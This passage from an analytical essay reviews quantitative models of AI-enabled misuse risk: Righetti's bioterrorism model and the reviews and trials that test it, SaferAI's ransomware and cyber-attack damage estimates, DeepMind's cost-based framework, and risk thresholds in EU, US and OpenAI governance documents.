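The largest direct change, the ten-point rise in L, may be too large. L is an average over everyone who puts in at least a month, and about two-thirds of them would give up before three months, whereas participants in the trial would have money and a laboratory for the full three months. If AI adds ten points for attackers who last that long and nothing for those who quit sooner, L rises by 0.32 × 10, or about 3 points, to roughly 4%. Using 4% instead of 11% in the model lowers the estimated annual chance of an epidemic from 1.1% to 0.7%. The ten-point rise could also be too small, because AI might persuade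 people to continue, or add more than ten points for those who work for a year.

The imagined trial is also small, with 100 participants. If the researchers split them evenly and AI really raised success from 1% to 11%, they would expect five or six successes with AI and probably none or one without. A standard statistical test would detect the difference only about a third of the time.

### Eleven reviewers

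Six specialists and five superforecasters (people with strong records in forecasting tournaments) reviewed the model in March and April 2025. The specialists included Rocco Casagrande, who had presented Gryphon Scientific's study of laboratory risks. Righetti tried to recruit specialists who disagreed with one another. Each reviewer gave a range for every parameter, saw the result the model calculated from those ranges, and then gave an overall judgement, which could differ from that result. Reviewers could revise their answers after reading a summary of everyone's reasoning.

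| Median estimate | Righetti | All 11 reviewers | The six specialists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual chance, baseline | 0.15% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| Annual chance, with AI | 1.0% | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| Deaths per year, baseline | 2,000 | 2,000 | 5,000 |
| Deaths per year, with AI | 14,000 | 8,000 | 7,000 |

Righetti concludes that the reviewers' estimates mostly matched his own, if somewhat lower for some results. That is fair for the totals, given that the reviewers' 90% range for deaths with AI ran from 550 to 250,000 a year. The estimates of how many deaths AI adds matter more to a developer deciding whether to add safeguards, and they agree less well. Righetti's figures give 12,000 a year, compared with 6,000 for all the reviewers and 2,000 for the specialists. The figures for the two groups are rough because each is the difference between two medians, which may come from different people.

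The agreement is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the reviewers had read Righetti's reasoning in a draft before giving their own numbers. Even so, some of their 90% ranges for the same parameter did not overlap. Their uncertainty grew with each step of the chain, as in the invented generator example. Their ranges typically spanned a factor of about 10 for the number of people, 100 for the chance of an epidemic and 1,000 for deaths.

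### A survey of 68 forecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit organisation that studies how well people predict, put similar questions to a larger group who had not seen Righetti's estimates. It published the results in July 2025, and *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* summarises them. The 46 experts in biology or biosecurity and 22 superforecasters estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, and how that chance would change if AI systems reached certain scores or abilities by early 2026.

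The median expert put the baseline risk at 0.3%. This is twice Righetti's figure, but the experts' question covered accidents, governments and organised groups as well as lone attackers, and it set the minimum number of deaths ten times higher.

| Condition | Median expert's estimate for 2028 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches the best team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make an influenza virus | 1.25% |
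| The same, with safeguards | 0.4% |

Under the safeguards, AI companies would keep their models closed and prevent users from getting past the built-in refusals, and the law would require companies that sell synthetic genetic material to check their customers and orders. Together these measures would cut the added risk by about nine-tenths, from 0.95 percentage points above the baseline to 0.1. This is an expert judgement about safeguards that work as described, not a measurement of existing ones.

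The middle two rows of the table are hard to reconcile. The troubleshooting test, the Virology Capabilities Test, asks about experiments that have gone wrong, so a high score suggests that an AI system might help someone in a laboratory. If half of all non-experts could make a virus, that would be direct evidence of such help on a very large scale, yet the median estimate for that outcome was slightly lower. The experts may have thought that other obstacles would dominate by then, or that an AI system with a high score would also help people who were already skilled. They may also have found it difficult to tell such small probabilities apart. In Righetti's model, by contrast, raising science graduates' success rate to 51% instead of 11% would increase the annual chance from 1.1% to 3.6%.

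The forecasters also underestimated how quickly AI would improve. Most did not expect an AI system to match the best virologists on the test until after 2030. In April 2025, before publishing the survey, the Institute found with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, that OpenAI's o3 model already did. By the median expert's estimate, the risk for 2028 should therefore be closer to 1.5% than to 0.3%. Whether the risk is that high depends on how well a written test predicts what people can do in a laboratory.

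The survey doesn't independently confirm Righetti's model, because he used the survey's answers to estimate L and recruited his five superforecasters from its participants. But he says he had not seen the survey's overall risk estimate when he made his own.

### A trial with 153 novices

In February 2026, Hong and colleagues published a randomized trial close to the one Righetti imagined. They gave 153 novices a series of laboratory tasks that stood in for the work of making a virus. One group could use AI models from mid-2025, and the other could use only the internet. In the AI group, 4 of 77 people (5.2%) completed the tasks, compared with 5 of 76 (6.6%) in the internet group.

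The trial had too few successes to show that AI had no effect. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 10 percentage points worse with AI to about 7 points better. This makes a 10-point gain unlikely, so mid-2025 AI models probably did not reach Righetti's laboratory threshold. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five separate tasks, which suggests a modest benefit, but none of those differences was statistically significant.

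The result weakens the link between test scores and risk. The models were from about the same period as o3, which had matched the best virologists on the written test. Knowing what went wrong in an experiment is evidently not enough for a beginner to carry one out. Mouton and colleagues had similarly found that teams with AI did not write significantly better plans than teams with the internet alone.

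The trial is much weaker evidence about newer models. No comparable result for a 2026 model seems to have been published, and the survey shows how quickly even well-informed expectations can go out of date. A later model might cross the threshold by giving better advice, or by watching a novice work and correcting mistakes as they happen, which Righetti describes as a possible next step. Test scores have not yet shown whether either would be enough.

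The trial also leaves out trained biologists, who account for about three-quarters of the baseline risk in Righetti's model. If AI doubled their success rate in the laboratory and helped no one else, the annual chance of an epidemic would rise from 0.16% to 0.28%.

The internet group's 6.6% is well above the 1% that Righetti assumed for science graduates without AI. Using that figure unadjusted in the model would double the baseline risk to 0.34%. This probably overstates the change, because the volunteers did not have to persevere alone for months and the tasks were a substitute for the full procedure. Still, the trial gives some reason to think that AI adds less than Righetti's scenario assumes and that the danger without AI is greater.

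### The sceptics and the record

Peppin and colleagues (*The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, 2024) reviewed the available research and found much of it speculative or weak in its methods. They concluded that current AI models did not pose an immediate biological risk, and called for studies that tested a clear account of how AI would cause harm. Righetti's model supplies such an account for one scenario, and the trial tests part of it. The trial's results for mid-2025 models were largely what Peppin and colleagues would have expected. Both they and Righetti could be right, because their conclusion was about existing models and Righetti's scenario is about future ones.

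An older argument is that laboratory work depends on tacit skill, which people learn by practising beside someone experienced and cannot easily get from text. Some specialists Righetti interviewed said that new students need months to carry out a procedure, even under supervision. Others replied that the best-known examples date from the 1980s and 1990s, that methods have since become simpler, and that talent varies a great deal. Variation in talent can matter in this kind of model because even 1% of 20 million science graduates is 200,000 people. The trial partly supports both sides, since AI advice did not turn many beginners into competent laboratory workers, but a few managed without it.

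Sceptics also argue from the historical record. Attacks with biological agents killed nine people from 1970 to 2019, according to a count Righetti cites, and no terrorist has succeeded with a contagious virus. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult with far more money and people than a lone attacker would have, failed several times to make biological weapons before it turned to nerve gas.

As with reactor accidents, though, a clean record is weak evidence that the risk is low. If the annual probability were 0.15%, there would be a 93% chance of seeing no such epidemic in 50 years, and at 1% the chance would still be 60%.

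The number of attempts is a better test. If people who would fail are as likely to try as people who would succeed, Righetti's rates imply about 2.6 attempts a year worldwide, each involving at least a month of work. Science graduates would make 0.6 of these attempts a year, or 18 in 30 years at today's numbers. Rose Hadshar, who compiled past cases for Righetti, found about two science graduates who might have pursued such a weapon if it had been within reach.

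Righetti replies that many plots never become public. He gives the example of the poison ricin, for which public records show about one incident every three years in the United States, though some specialists he interviewed believed that more than ten people a year intend to use it. Hidden attempts on that scale would more than account for the gap between 2 and 18. But nobody has shown that they exist for viruses, and people who seek a simple poison may be a poor guide to people who want to start an epidemic.

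An appendix to Righetti's own report gives a much lower rate of about one in a billion per person per year, the average of an estimate from past incidents and one from extreme beliefs. The model uses one in 33 million for science graduates and one in 100 million for everyone else. The lower figure may come from an earlier stage of the work, since the appendix describes the survey as unfinished. The choice of rate greatly affects the estimated effect of AI. With one in a billion for both groups, doubled when AI arrives as in the original model, the annual chance of an epidemic rises from 0.12% to 0.28%. With the published rates, it rises from 0.16% to 1.14%.

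Righetti's model still treats attackers' choices as an input, which the National Research Council had criticized in the BTRA. He doubles R by hand because an easier attack may tempt more people, and suggests that later models calculate this effect. It matters because higher success and more attempts compound each other. In his simulations, if only science graduates' success rate in the laboratory rises, to about 10%, expected deaths stay below 10,000 a year. If instead one in a million of them tries each year, expected deaths stay below 33,000. If both happen, expected deaths exceed 100,000.

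More laboratory trials can narrow the range for L, but they cannot show how many people would try. Righetti thinks government agencies may be able to learn more, because they have private information about plots. That information might at least show whether the rate among science graduates is closer to one in 33 million or one in a billion.

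## From benchmark scores to the cost of cyber attacks, 2025 to 2026

Righetti had to guess how many people would try to start an epidemic, because almost nobody ever has. Cyber criminals, however, attack companies every day, and police forces, security firms and some victims publish figures on what the attacks cost. SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk management, chose cyber crime for its first full attempt to calculate the risk from AI misuse. In December 2025 it published a general method and nine models of cyber attacks.

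In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) said they started with cyber attacks because AI is already making cyber crime worse and because the harm is well suited to measurement. Most of the harm is financial, so analysts can add up losses from very different kinds of attack in one unit. The nine models count only economic damage, so they leave out any deaths when an attack shuts down a hospital or a power grid.

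The records are far from complete, though. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) points out that attackers publish little about themselves and that victims often hide attacks to protect their reputations. Hardly anyone records failed attacks, so analysts cannot calculate how often attacks succeed.

### Ten gangs without AI

The method has six steps:

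1. Choose a set of scenarios, each with a type of attacker, a type of target and a type of attack.
2. Break each scenario into quantities that someone can estimate.
3. Estimate each quantity for attackers who make little or no use of AI (the baseline risk).
4. Choose key risk indicators, which are measurable signs of what an AI system can do, such as benchmark scores.
5. Ask experts how each quantity would change if attackers had an AI system with a given score.
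6. Combine the answers by Monte Carlo simulation.

In every scenario the quantities fit one formula:

expected damage per year = attackers × attempts per attacker per year × chance of success × damage per success

The nine scenarios range from email fraud by amateurs to the theft of weapons manufacturers' designs by the best-equipped government agencies. In the scenario that SaferAI documented most fully, a gang of about ten people with about $1 million in funding attacks companies with 75 to 250 employees. The gang rents ransomware from a larger criminal group and uses it to lock a company's files until the company pays. It also steals copies of the files and threatens to publish them.

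Nobody has counted these gangs, so Murray and colleagues worked down from a larger number. They assumed that about 700 groups and individuals worldwide rent ransomware, and that 200 of these are gangs of about ten. They took 40% of those to attack companies of this size, 40% of the remainder to both lock and steal files, and 29% of what was left to use the way in that the scenario describes:

200 × 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.29 ≈ 9, which they rounded to 10

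The second 40% is shaky, because several of the paper's sources found data theft in 83% to 96% of ransomware cases, although they did not all count the same thing. Using 90% instead would raise the estimate to 21 gangs and double the estimated damage. The published 90% range, from 1 to 40 gangs, includes this figure.

They estimated the number of attempted attacks a year in three ways, getting 150 from a gang's workload, 350 from past successes, and 400 from the income a gang would need to stay together. They settled on 200. Both higher figures assume that 10% of attacks succeed, but the model later calculates a success rate of 6.4%. Using that rate would raise them to about 550 and 625, above the top of the published range. Another mistake may have made the 350 too high. Some of the records of past successes count attacks per "affiliate", which can mean a whole gang, but the calculation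 treats them as attacks per person. If those records describe gangs, the 350 falls to 35.

SaferAI estimated the chance of success using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that divides cyber attacks into 14 stages. The analysts kept only the stages where failure would end the attack. For each, they asked how likely the attacker was to pass it after passing the previous one. Nine stages in this scenario have a real chance of failure, and the probabilities of passing them range from 50% to 90%. Multiplying these gives a 6.4% chance that the attack succeeds.

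A successful attack costs the victim about $650,000 in recovery and lost business. About 30% of victims pay a ransom, and the average payment is about $550,000, which adds $165,000 per attack. The total is therefore about $0.8 million, and the baseline risk is:

10 × 200 × 0.064 × $0.8 million ≈ $102 million a year

Murray and colleagues checked part of this against an outside figure. In their scenario, the gangs collect about $20 million a year in ransoms. If all of the roughly 3,000 people in the business earned as much per person, ransoms worldwide would total about $600 million a year. The analysis firm Chainalysis counted $813 million in 2024, which is decent agreement for such a rough calculation. But ransoms make up only a fifth of the damage in the model, and the figure of 3,000 people is another of SaferAI's assumptions.

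### From a puzzle to a probability

SaferAI considered 24 cyber benchmarks as key risk indicators and kept two, Cybench and BountyBench. It rejected the others, often because they used multiple-choice questions or relied on a language model to mark the answers. Cybench has 40 puzzles from hacking competitions and measures their difficulty by how long the fastest human team took. BountyBench has 40 real software flaws for which companies had paid rewards. Its tasks have no natural order of difficulty, so language models ranked them and a security expert checked part of the ranking.

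An earlier study by some of the same researchers, published in March 2025, had used Cybench scores to estimate a single quantity. The December models did this for every uncertain quantity in a scenario. For each quantity, experts imagined that criminals had an AI system able to solve every benchmark task up to a certain difficulty. The experts then estimated the quantity, such as the chance that the criminals would get into a company's network.

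Some of the pairings are weak. Neither benchmark tests persuasion, so SaferAI linked Cybench to the chance that a victim pays, reasoning that some of its puzzles involve encryption and that better encryption might strengthen a gang's bargaining position. Murray and colleagues admit that the size of the ransom probably has little to do with either benchmark.

SaferAI approached 43 security experts, and nine agreed to take part. They followed the IDEA protocol ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate"). Working alone, each expert gave a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value, a best guess, and a percentage for how confident they were that the true value lay between the lowest and highest. The experts then met online to compare their reasons, with superforecasters leading the discussion, and afterwards gave a second set of estimates alone. Each expert had to make 50 such estimates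 for this one scenario, because it had ten quantities and five levels of difficulty.

The discussion revealed disagreements that a number alone would not have shown. Some experts expected AI to lead to new gangs, while others said the main obstacle was being accepted by the criminal groups that rent out ransomware, not technical skill. They agreed that AI could save gangs a lot of time, but some doubted that gangs would use that time for more attacks, because these would attract attention. They were especially unsure whether an AI system that was good at programming would also be good at negotiating a ransom.

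Some experts handled the task better than others. One gave a figure for attackers with AI that was a third of the baseline figure, and another gave the same answer for every level of difficulty. SaferAI checked whether experts gave wider ranges when their estimates were far from everyone else's, since being far from the others is some reason to be less certain. The correlation was 0.8 for one expert and 0.08 for another, with an average of 0.38. This measures consistency rather than accuracy, since all nine experts could have been wrong together.

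SaferAI then had to choose a task to represent the ability of the best AI of the time. On BountyBench, the best system had solved five tasks, which ranked 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st from easiest to hardest. SaferAI added these ranks to get 113, then counted up from rank 1 for as long as the running total stayed within 113. This took it to rank 14, with a total of 105, so it treated the system as able to solve the 14 easiest tasks. The real system had solved only two of those 14, along with three much harder tasks, so the experts were judging a hypothetical system. Murray and colleagues call the procedure imperfect, but it is hard to think of a good way to reduce an uneven set of abilities to one number.

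The experts also had to assume that criminals could use all of the system's abilities, because existing safeguards were easy to get past. That assumption was reasonable in 2025, but it means the models, like capability thresholds, do not show how much a safeguard reduces risk. SaferAI suggests adding a factor for the chance that an attacker gets unrestricted access.

### Experts played by a language model

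The nine scenarios needed thousands of estimates, far more than SaferAI could get from human experts. For the eight scenarios other than ransomware, it had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, play five experts with different backgrounds, such as a network defence specialist and an analyst of criminal groups. It also ran these simulated experts on the ransomware scenario to compare their estimates with those of the nine human experts.

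The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average and never more than 15% away. Their estimates of the number of gangs, the number of attacks and the damage were up to 70% lower. If all three were 70% lower, their product would be too low by a factor of 37, even if the probabilities matched. Murray and colleagues found that the human experts predicted a much larger increase in damage from AI than the simulated experts did, in some cases more than ten times larger.

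The simulated experts also disagreed with one another less than the human experts did. Their agreement is weak evidence because one language model played all five roles, and the roles are likely to share its mistakes, just as two generators of the same make are likely to share faults. The simulated experts sometimes predicted that a more capable AI system would help attackers less, which makes no sense when that system can do everything the less capable one can.

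One security expert reviewed all the simulated estimates for implausible values. Such a review can catch gross errors, such as an estimate that an AI system would multiply the number of gangs by a thousand. But one person's approval shows only that the numbers seemed plausible to that person, and the nine human experts had differed widely about similar quantities. The reviewer also saw the estimates before judging what was plausible, which may have biased the reviewer towards them. SaferAI acknowledges this problem in its reviews of the baseline models, where experts were shown a finished model.

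### What AI added

The table below shows the most likely values for the ransomware scenario, with the simulated experts' estimates in the last two columns. Four stages of the attack already succeeded at least 85% of the time, so SaferAI did not ask how AI would change them. The last four rows are hand calculations from the most likely values.

| Quantity | Without AI | Best AI of October 2025 | AI that solves the hardest tasks |
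|---|---|---|---|
| Gangs | 10 | 12 | 18 |
| Attacks per gang per year | 200 | 215 | 250 |
| Getting in | 60% | 66% | 77% |
| Running malicious software | 50% | 61% | 60% |
| Gaining administrator rights | 70% | 76% | 82% |
| Spreading through the network | 65% | 70% | 71% |
| Locking the files | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| Four other stages combined | 59% | 59% | 59% |
| Chance that an attack succeeds | 6.4% | 10.4% | 13.2% |
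| Damage per success | $0.8m | $0.9m | $0.95m |
| Damage per year | $100m | $250m | $560m |

Each improvement in the middle column is modest. The largest is a rise of about a fifth in the chance of successfully running malicious software. Multiplied together, the changes make the annual damage 2.4 times as large.

SaferAI's simulation gives lower figures than the table. The most likely chance of success is 1.6% for the middle column and 4.4% for the last, compared with 10.4% and 13.2% in the table. The most likely damage with the best AI of 2025 is $103 million a year, with a 90% range from $9 million to $1.7 billion. This is close to the baseline of $102 million, but that doesn't show that AI made no difference, because SaferAI calculated the two figures differently. It got the baseline by multiplying the most likely values, and the $103 million by drawing from the whole range of each quantity.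 The ranges for several stages extend much further down than up. For example, the estimate for getting in is most likely 66% but could be as low as 18% or as high as 93%. Multiplying only the most likely values ignores this and gives a higher answer.

The average is about $450 million a year if the simulated results follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. Neither the $103 million nor the table's $250 million is the average.

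Murray and colleagues compared averages for all nine scenarios and found that seven rose when attackers had the best AI of 2025. The increase was largest for amateurs sending fraudulent emails, since AI already writes convincing personal messages and collects information about the recipients. SaferAI had only included scenarios in which it expected AI to help, which makes the count of seven less impressive.

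In the other two scenarios, espionage by a leading government agency and ransomware attacks on large companies, the estimated damage fell. The simulated experts argued that current AI tools could mislead skilled attackers and slow them down. But part of the fall comes from the arithmetic. For quantities such as the number of attackers, the average depends on the ends of the range:

average = (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6

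Suppose the baseline is most likely 10 attackers, with a range of 1 to 100. The average is 23.5. A simulated expert thinks AI will raise the most likely number to 12, but gives a narrower range of 6 to 30. The average falls 40% to 14, even though the expert predicted a rise. SaferAI noticed that its simulated experts often narrowed the ranges this way. The same effect probably hides some of the increase in the other seven scenarios.

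SaferAI split each change among the four factors in the formula to find out what drove it. Because the factors multiply, a factor's share depends on the logarithm of its increase. In the middle column of the table, the higher chance of success accounts for more than half of the increase in damage, and the number of gangs for about a fifth. The shares are quite different in other scenarios, and no factor dominated in all of them, though the number of attempts per attacker was never the most important.

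There was no consistent pattern across the stages of an attack either. The paper's summary lists getting in, running malicious software, and doing the final damage as the three stages where AI helped most. The main text adds gaining administrator rights and spreading through the network. These five of the 14 stages cover a large part of any attack, so they give a company only a rough idea of where to spend its security budget.

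SaferAI also wanted to learn whether AI would let attackers move on to larger targets. It modelled the same kind of gang attacking small and large companies, and the same kind of government agency attacking small and large power companies. In these models, AI increased the number of gangs attacking small companies but barely changed the number attacking large ones. For power companies, the number of attackers grew more for large ones, but the number of successful attacks grew more for small ones.

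Murray and colleagues "do not recommend making use of the exact numbers for decision-making". They think the models can still help people set priorities, because comparisons need less precision than totals. Defenders of reactor PRAs made the same argument. But here the narrower ranges lowered the estimates much more in some scenarios than in others, so the comparisons are unreliable too.

### Measuring the cost of an attack instead

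Earlier in 2025, Mikel Rodriguez and colleagues at Google DeepMind took a different approach in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, which Murray and colleagues describe in their methodology paper. The DeepMind team drew on more than 12,000 real incidents in which attackers had tried to use AI to choose a set of typical attacks. Experts estimated how much of an attacker's effort went into each step. The team called a step a bottleneck if it took at least 10% of the total effort, then measured how much AI reduced the cost of each bottleneck.

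Suppose an attack costs $100,000, of which one step takes $50,000 and another $3,000. The first step is a bottleneck. An AI system that halves its cost reduces the cost of the whole attack to $75,000, while one that makes the second step free saves only $3,000. A developer who tested an AI system on the second step would learn very little about the danger, even if the system performed well.

This approach avoids the most speculative parts of SaferAI's formula, the estimates of how many gangs exist and how much damage each attack does. Researchers can directly measure how long a task takes with and without AI. The approach also reflects how AI saves many criminals time on tasks they could already do.

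A saving in cost does not by itself determine the risk, because a gang with a fixed budget could use the saving in the example to launch a third more attacks or could keep the money. To estimate annual damage from the $75,000 figure, an analyst would need most of the quantities that SaferAI tried to estimate. SaferAI prefers probabilities partly because they also apply to other dangers, such as biological attacks, where the chance of failure may matter more than the cost.

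### One large question or many small ones

SaferAI and DeepMind both ask experts about the parts of an attack. Some critics would rather give experts a full description of an AI system and ask how much damage it will do in a year.

Their main argument is that the formula leaves out how people respond. In the simulated experts' most likely estimates for the ransomware scenario, about a third of victims pay, and the payment is a little over $600,000. Multiplying the estimates by hand, as in the table, gives a gang $2.1 million a year in ransoms without AI and about $4.7 million with the best AI of 2025. The number of gangs grows only from 10 to 12, though such profits might be expected to attract many new criminals. The simulated experts cited obstacles such as the money and criminal contacts that a new gang needs. But nobody asked them what would happen if incomes more than doubled, because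 each question covered only one quantity.

Companies would also respond. If rising losses led them to fix their software faster and this halved attackers' chance of getting in, the annual damage would halve too. SaferAI's models hold the defences constant, on the grounds that attackers are likely to adopt AI sooner than defenders. That may be true for a year or two, but it is a poor assumption for an AI system that can solve every task in both benchmarks, since companies could use the same system to find flaws in their own software. The National Research Council had made a similar objection to the BTRA.

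The critics also think two benchmark scores are a poor summary of an AI system. An expert who has used the system, or read a detailed account of its abilities, has better evidence than one who knows only which puzzles it can solve.

The argument for asking small questions is that people can answer them more easily and are more likely to interpret them the same way. If one expert predicts damage of $50 million and another $5 billion, they may disagree about AI, or they may have different kinds of attack in mind. Some studies from the 1980s and 1990s found that breaking a question into parts improved estimates, though they did not involve AI. Murray and colleagues add that critics can see exactly where they disagree with a detailed estimate. The problems described above with the numbers of gangs and attacks support this, because nobody could have found them in a single figure for total damage.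 A company also cannot use a single figure to decide which part of its defences to improve.

The critics can answer part of this. Experts who agree on every small question but disagree about the total must disagree about the formula. An analyst who collects only the small answers and multiplies them hides that disagreement by choosing the formula for everyone.

SaferAI concedes that treating the quantities as independent is a limitation. For example, suppose there are equally likely to be 5 or 15 gangs in a given year, and an attack is equally likely to cost $0.4 million or $1.2 million. If the two are independent, the average of their product is $8 million. If large profits attract gangs, so that the high values occur together, the average rises to $10 million. If companies improve their defences when there are more gangs, so that high values of one occur with low values of the other, it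 falls to $6 million. Statistical methods can include such links, but experts would have to estimate an additional number for each one.

The critics have shown that the formula omits effects that could greatly change the answer, but not that experts who are asked for a total consider those effects or estimate them correctly. SaferAI's method has the advantage of exposing its assumptions to criticism, but SaferAI has not shown that its totals are more accurate. The obvious test is to ask the same experts for both the formula's inputs and a direct estimate of the total, then compare the results with what happens later. SaferAI would like to try this, but has lacked the time and money.

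### Testing the estimates

A benchmark is useful in this method only while AI systems still fail some of its tasks. Once they solve them all, the risk model gives the same estimate for every more capable system. In February 2025, the best AI systems solved about 20% of Cybench. By October, Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved about 55% of the tasks that its developer tested. At that rate, AI systems would have solved every Cybench task by about the summer of 2026, so the last column of the ransomware table may already be the relevant one for Cybench.

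BountyBench was harder, with a best score of 12.5%. But that score came from an older system, and the public results included no newer ones when SaferAI ran its models. Murray and colleagues accept that they probably underestimated what AI could do at the time.

The methodology paper says that SaferAI validated its approach through extensive use on cyber attacks. This use shows that analysts can carry out the six steps, but not that the results are correct. When SaferAI published the estimates, it had not compared them with later incidents. Murray and colleagues say there is still too little data on harm that can be linked directly to AI. They suggest that analysts review a model if it predicts a tenfold increase in damage but annual losses barely change.

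Even that test would be difficult for the ransomware scenario. The gangs' ransoms of about $20 million a year are less than 3% of the worldwide total. According to Chainalysis, that total fell by about 36%, or roughly $450 million, in 2024. A tenfold increase in the scenario's ransoms would add about $190 million, less than half the size of the 2024 drop. A rise or fall in worldwide payments in 2026 would therefore, on its own, provide very little evidence about whether the estimates for these gangs were right.

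A useful test would need records of attacks on companies of this size, including failed attacks, and evidence of whether the attackers used AI. Security companies and AI developers hold some of this information. SaferAI has suggested using private data like the data DeepMind's researchers got from Google's security teams.

One incident fits the estimates for the espionage scenario badly. The simulated experts predicted that the AI of 2025 would slightly hinder a leading government agency, but Murray and colleagues cite a report by Anthropic, from the same year, on a spying campaign that attackers had used AI to run. This is a reason to ask human experts about the scenario before relying on the simulated ones, although one campaign cannot show that AI raises the average damage from espionage, and its methods may have differed from those in the scenario.

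## Numbers in rules and release decisions, 2024 to 2026

Murray and colleagues advised against basing decisions on the exact figures in their models of cyber attacks. But AI companies keep releasing new systems, and each time they accept some level of risk, whether or not anyone has estimated it. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) considers how much such estimates should influence release decisions.

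### From a risk limit to a test

Koessler and colleagues compare capability thresholds with two other kinds of limit. A compute threshold limits the amount of computation used to train an AI system, which is easy to measure but a poor guide to danger. A risk threshold limits the harm itself. An example could be a rule that an AI system must not raise the annual probability of a billion-dollar cyber attack by more than one percentage point.

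Koessler and colleagues advised companies to set a risk threshold, use it to help choose a capability threshold, and then rely mainly on the capability threshold, because they thought risk estimates too unreliable to settle decisions. In principle, risk thresholds let a company compare different dangers in the same units and spend its safety budget where it prevents the most harm. Setting the limit before seeing the estimate also prevents the company from deciding afterwards that whatever risk it found is acceptable.

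Righetti's model of bioterrorism can illustrate this. Suppose a regulator allows AI to add at most 0.1 percentage points to the annual chance of a deliberate epidemic. In the model, if AI raises science graduates' success rate in the laboratory by one percentage point and changes nothing else, the annual chance rises by about 0.03 points. The capability threshold is therefore an increase of about 3 points in their success rate, and a developer can test for it without estimating the number of attackers again.

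However, the threshold depends on how many people would try:

| Science graduates who attempt an attack each year | Rise in laboratory success that reaches the limit |
|---|---|
| 1 in 33 million (Righetti's main estimate) | 3 points |
| 1 in 100 million | 10 points |
| 1 in a billion (the estimate in his appendix) | 96 points |

With the first rate, a developer would need extra safeguards for a system that helped only slightly, while with the last it would need them only for a system that could teach almost every science graduate to make a virus. A 3-point rise would also be hard to detect, since the 2026 trial with 153 novices narrowed the effect of AI only to a range of about 17 points. These problems support the advice to treat the estimate as one consideration among several.

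A regulator must also decide what the limit covers. Koessler and colleagues cite US rocket launch rules, which used to allow a risk of 30 in a million each from debris, toxic gas and blast. Regulators later replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three combined, which is about the same total. If an AI developer could split one danger into ten scenarios and apply the full limit to each, it could accept ten times the risk.

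The choice of baseline raises a similar problem. Suppose 20 companies each release a system that adds 0.05 points to the annual chance of an epidemic. If each company counts its competitors' systems as part of the baseline, all 20 pass the 0.1-point test, but together they add one point. Koessler and colleagues warn that companies could use one another's recklessness as an excuse.

Other industries provide little guidance on where to set the limit. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, the acceptable frequency ranges from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion a year, depending on the country and industry. British regulators consider the risk from transporting dangerous substances unacceptable if such an accident is more likely than 1 in 10,000 a year. In Righetti's scenario, AI adds 0.85 percentage points to the annual chance of an epidemic that kills more than 10,000 people, which is 85 times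 the British limit. Even at the lowest rate of attempts in the table, it adds 0.16 points, or 16 times the limit.

Even a very uncertain estimate can show whether a risk is above or below a limit. But people accept the risks of transporting chemicals because of the benefits, and the benefits of AI may justify a different limit. Koessler and colleagues think regulators have more legitimacy than companies to make that judgement.

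### What the rules require

The European Union has made risk modelling part of its official guidance. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, published in July 2025, is part of a voluntary code of practice that AI companies can follow to comply with the EU's AI Act. Its drafters expected it to apply to between five and 15 companies, those with the most advanced systems. For each serious risk, a company that signs the code agrees to:

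1. develop scenarios of how the harm could happen;
2. model the risk with methods that are at least state of the art;
3. estimate the probability and severity of the harm;
4. compare the risk with criteria for what is acceptable, leaving a safety margin;
5. go ahead only if the risk is acceptable, and otherwise restrict the system or add safeguards and assess it again.

The company must send the results to the EU's AI Office, along with a comparison of the risk with and without safeguards. It must also describe what would invalidate its reasons for thinking the risk acceptable. These requirements cover much of what critics found missing from companies' first plans, but the public may see only a summary.

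The estimate can be a word instead of a number. The European Commission lists "moderate" as an example of an adequate estimate, along with a grid of words such as "unlikely" and "high" and a range of percentages and euros. Companies must define their levels of acceptable risk by what the AI system can do, and may add risk estimates. They choose these levels themselves but must justify them. A company could therefore follow the code without calculating an expected number of deaths. The requirement to use state-of-the-art methods might make a one-word estimate harder to defend as quantitative methods improve.

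Koessler and colleagues note that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's AI Risk Management Framework recommends that companies define "risk tolerances" but gives little advice on how to do so. A 2023 presidential order instead used a compute threshold, requiring companies to notify the government about systems trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that an AI system will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The act does not specify how probable the incident must be.

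*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) suggests a useful standard for all such rules, which is that a threshold should be specific enough for evaluators with the same information to agree on whether a system has crossed it. The terms "moderate" and "material" are unlikely to meet that standard.

### Risk reports in words

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. This is the harm OpenAI most wants to prevent, but it has not defined what probability of it is too high. The definition does not distinguish a one in ten chance of such a disaster from a one in a million chance.

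The definition is also ambiguous when the harm is an average. Righetti's estimate of 12,000 extra deaths a year exceeds "thousands of people", but almost every year would have no epidemic, and the rare epidemic would kill far more than 12,000. OpenAI could reasonably say that its definition refers to the size of a disaster, not the yearly average.

In May 2026, OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to explain how it meets the EU code and California's law. Its earlier framework remains the foundation for managing the most serious risks. OpenAI uses risk scenarios and threat models, and counts "foreseeable and material risks of severe harm" among the risks it must manage, but people who agree on every scenario could still disagree about which risks are material.

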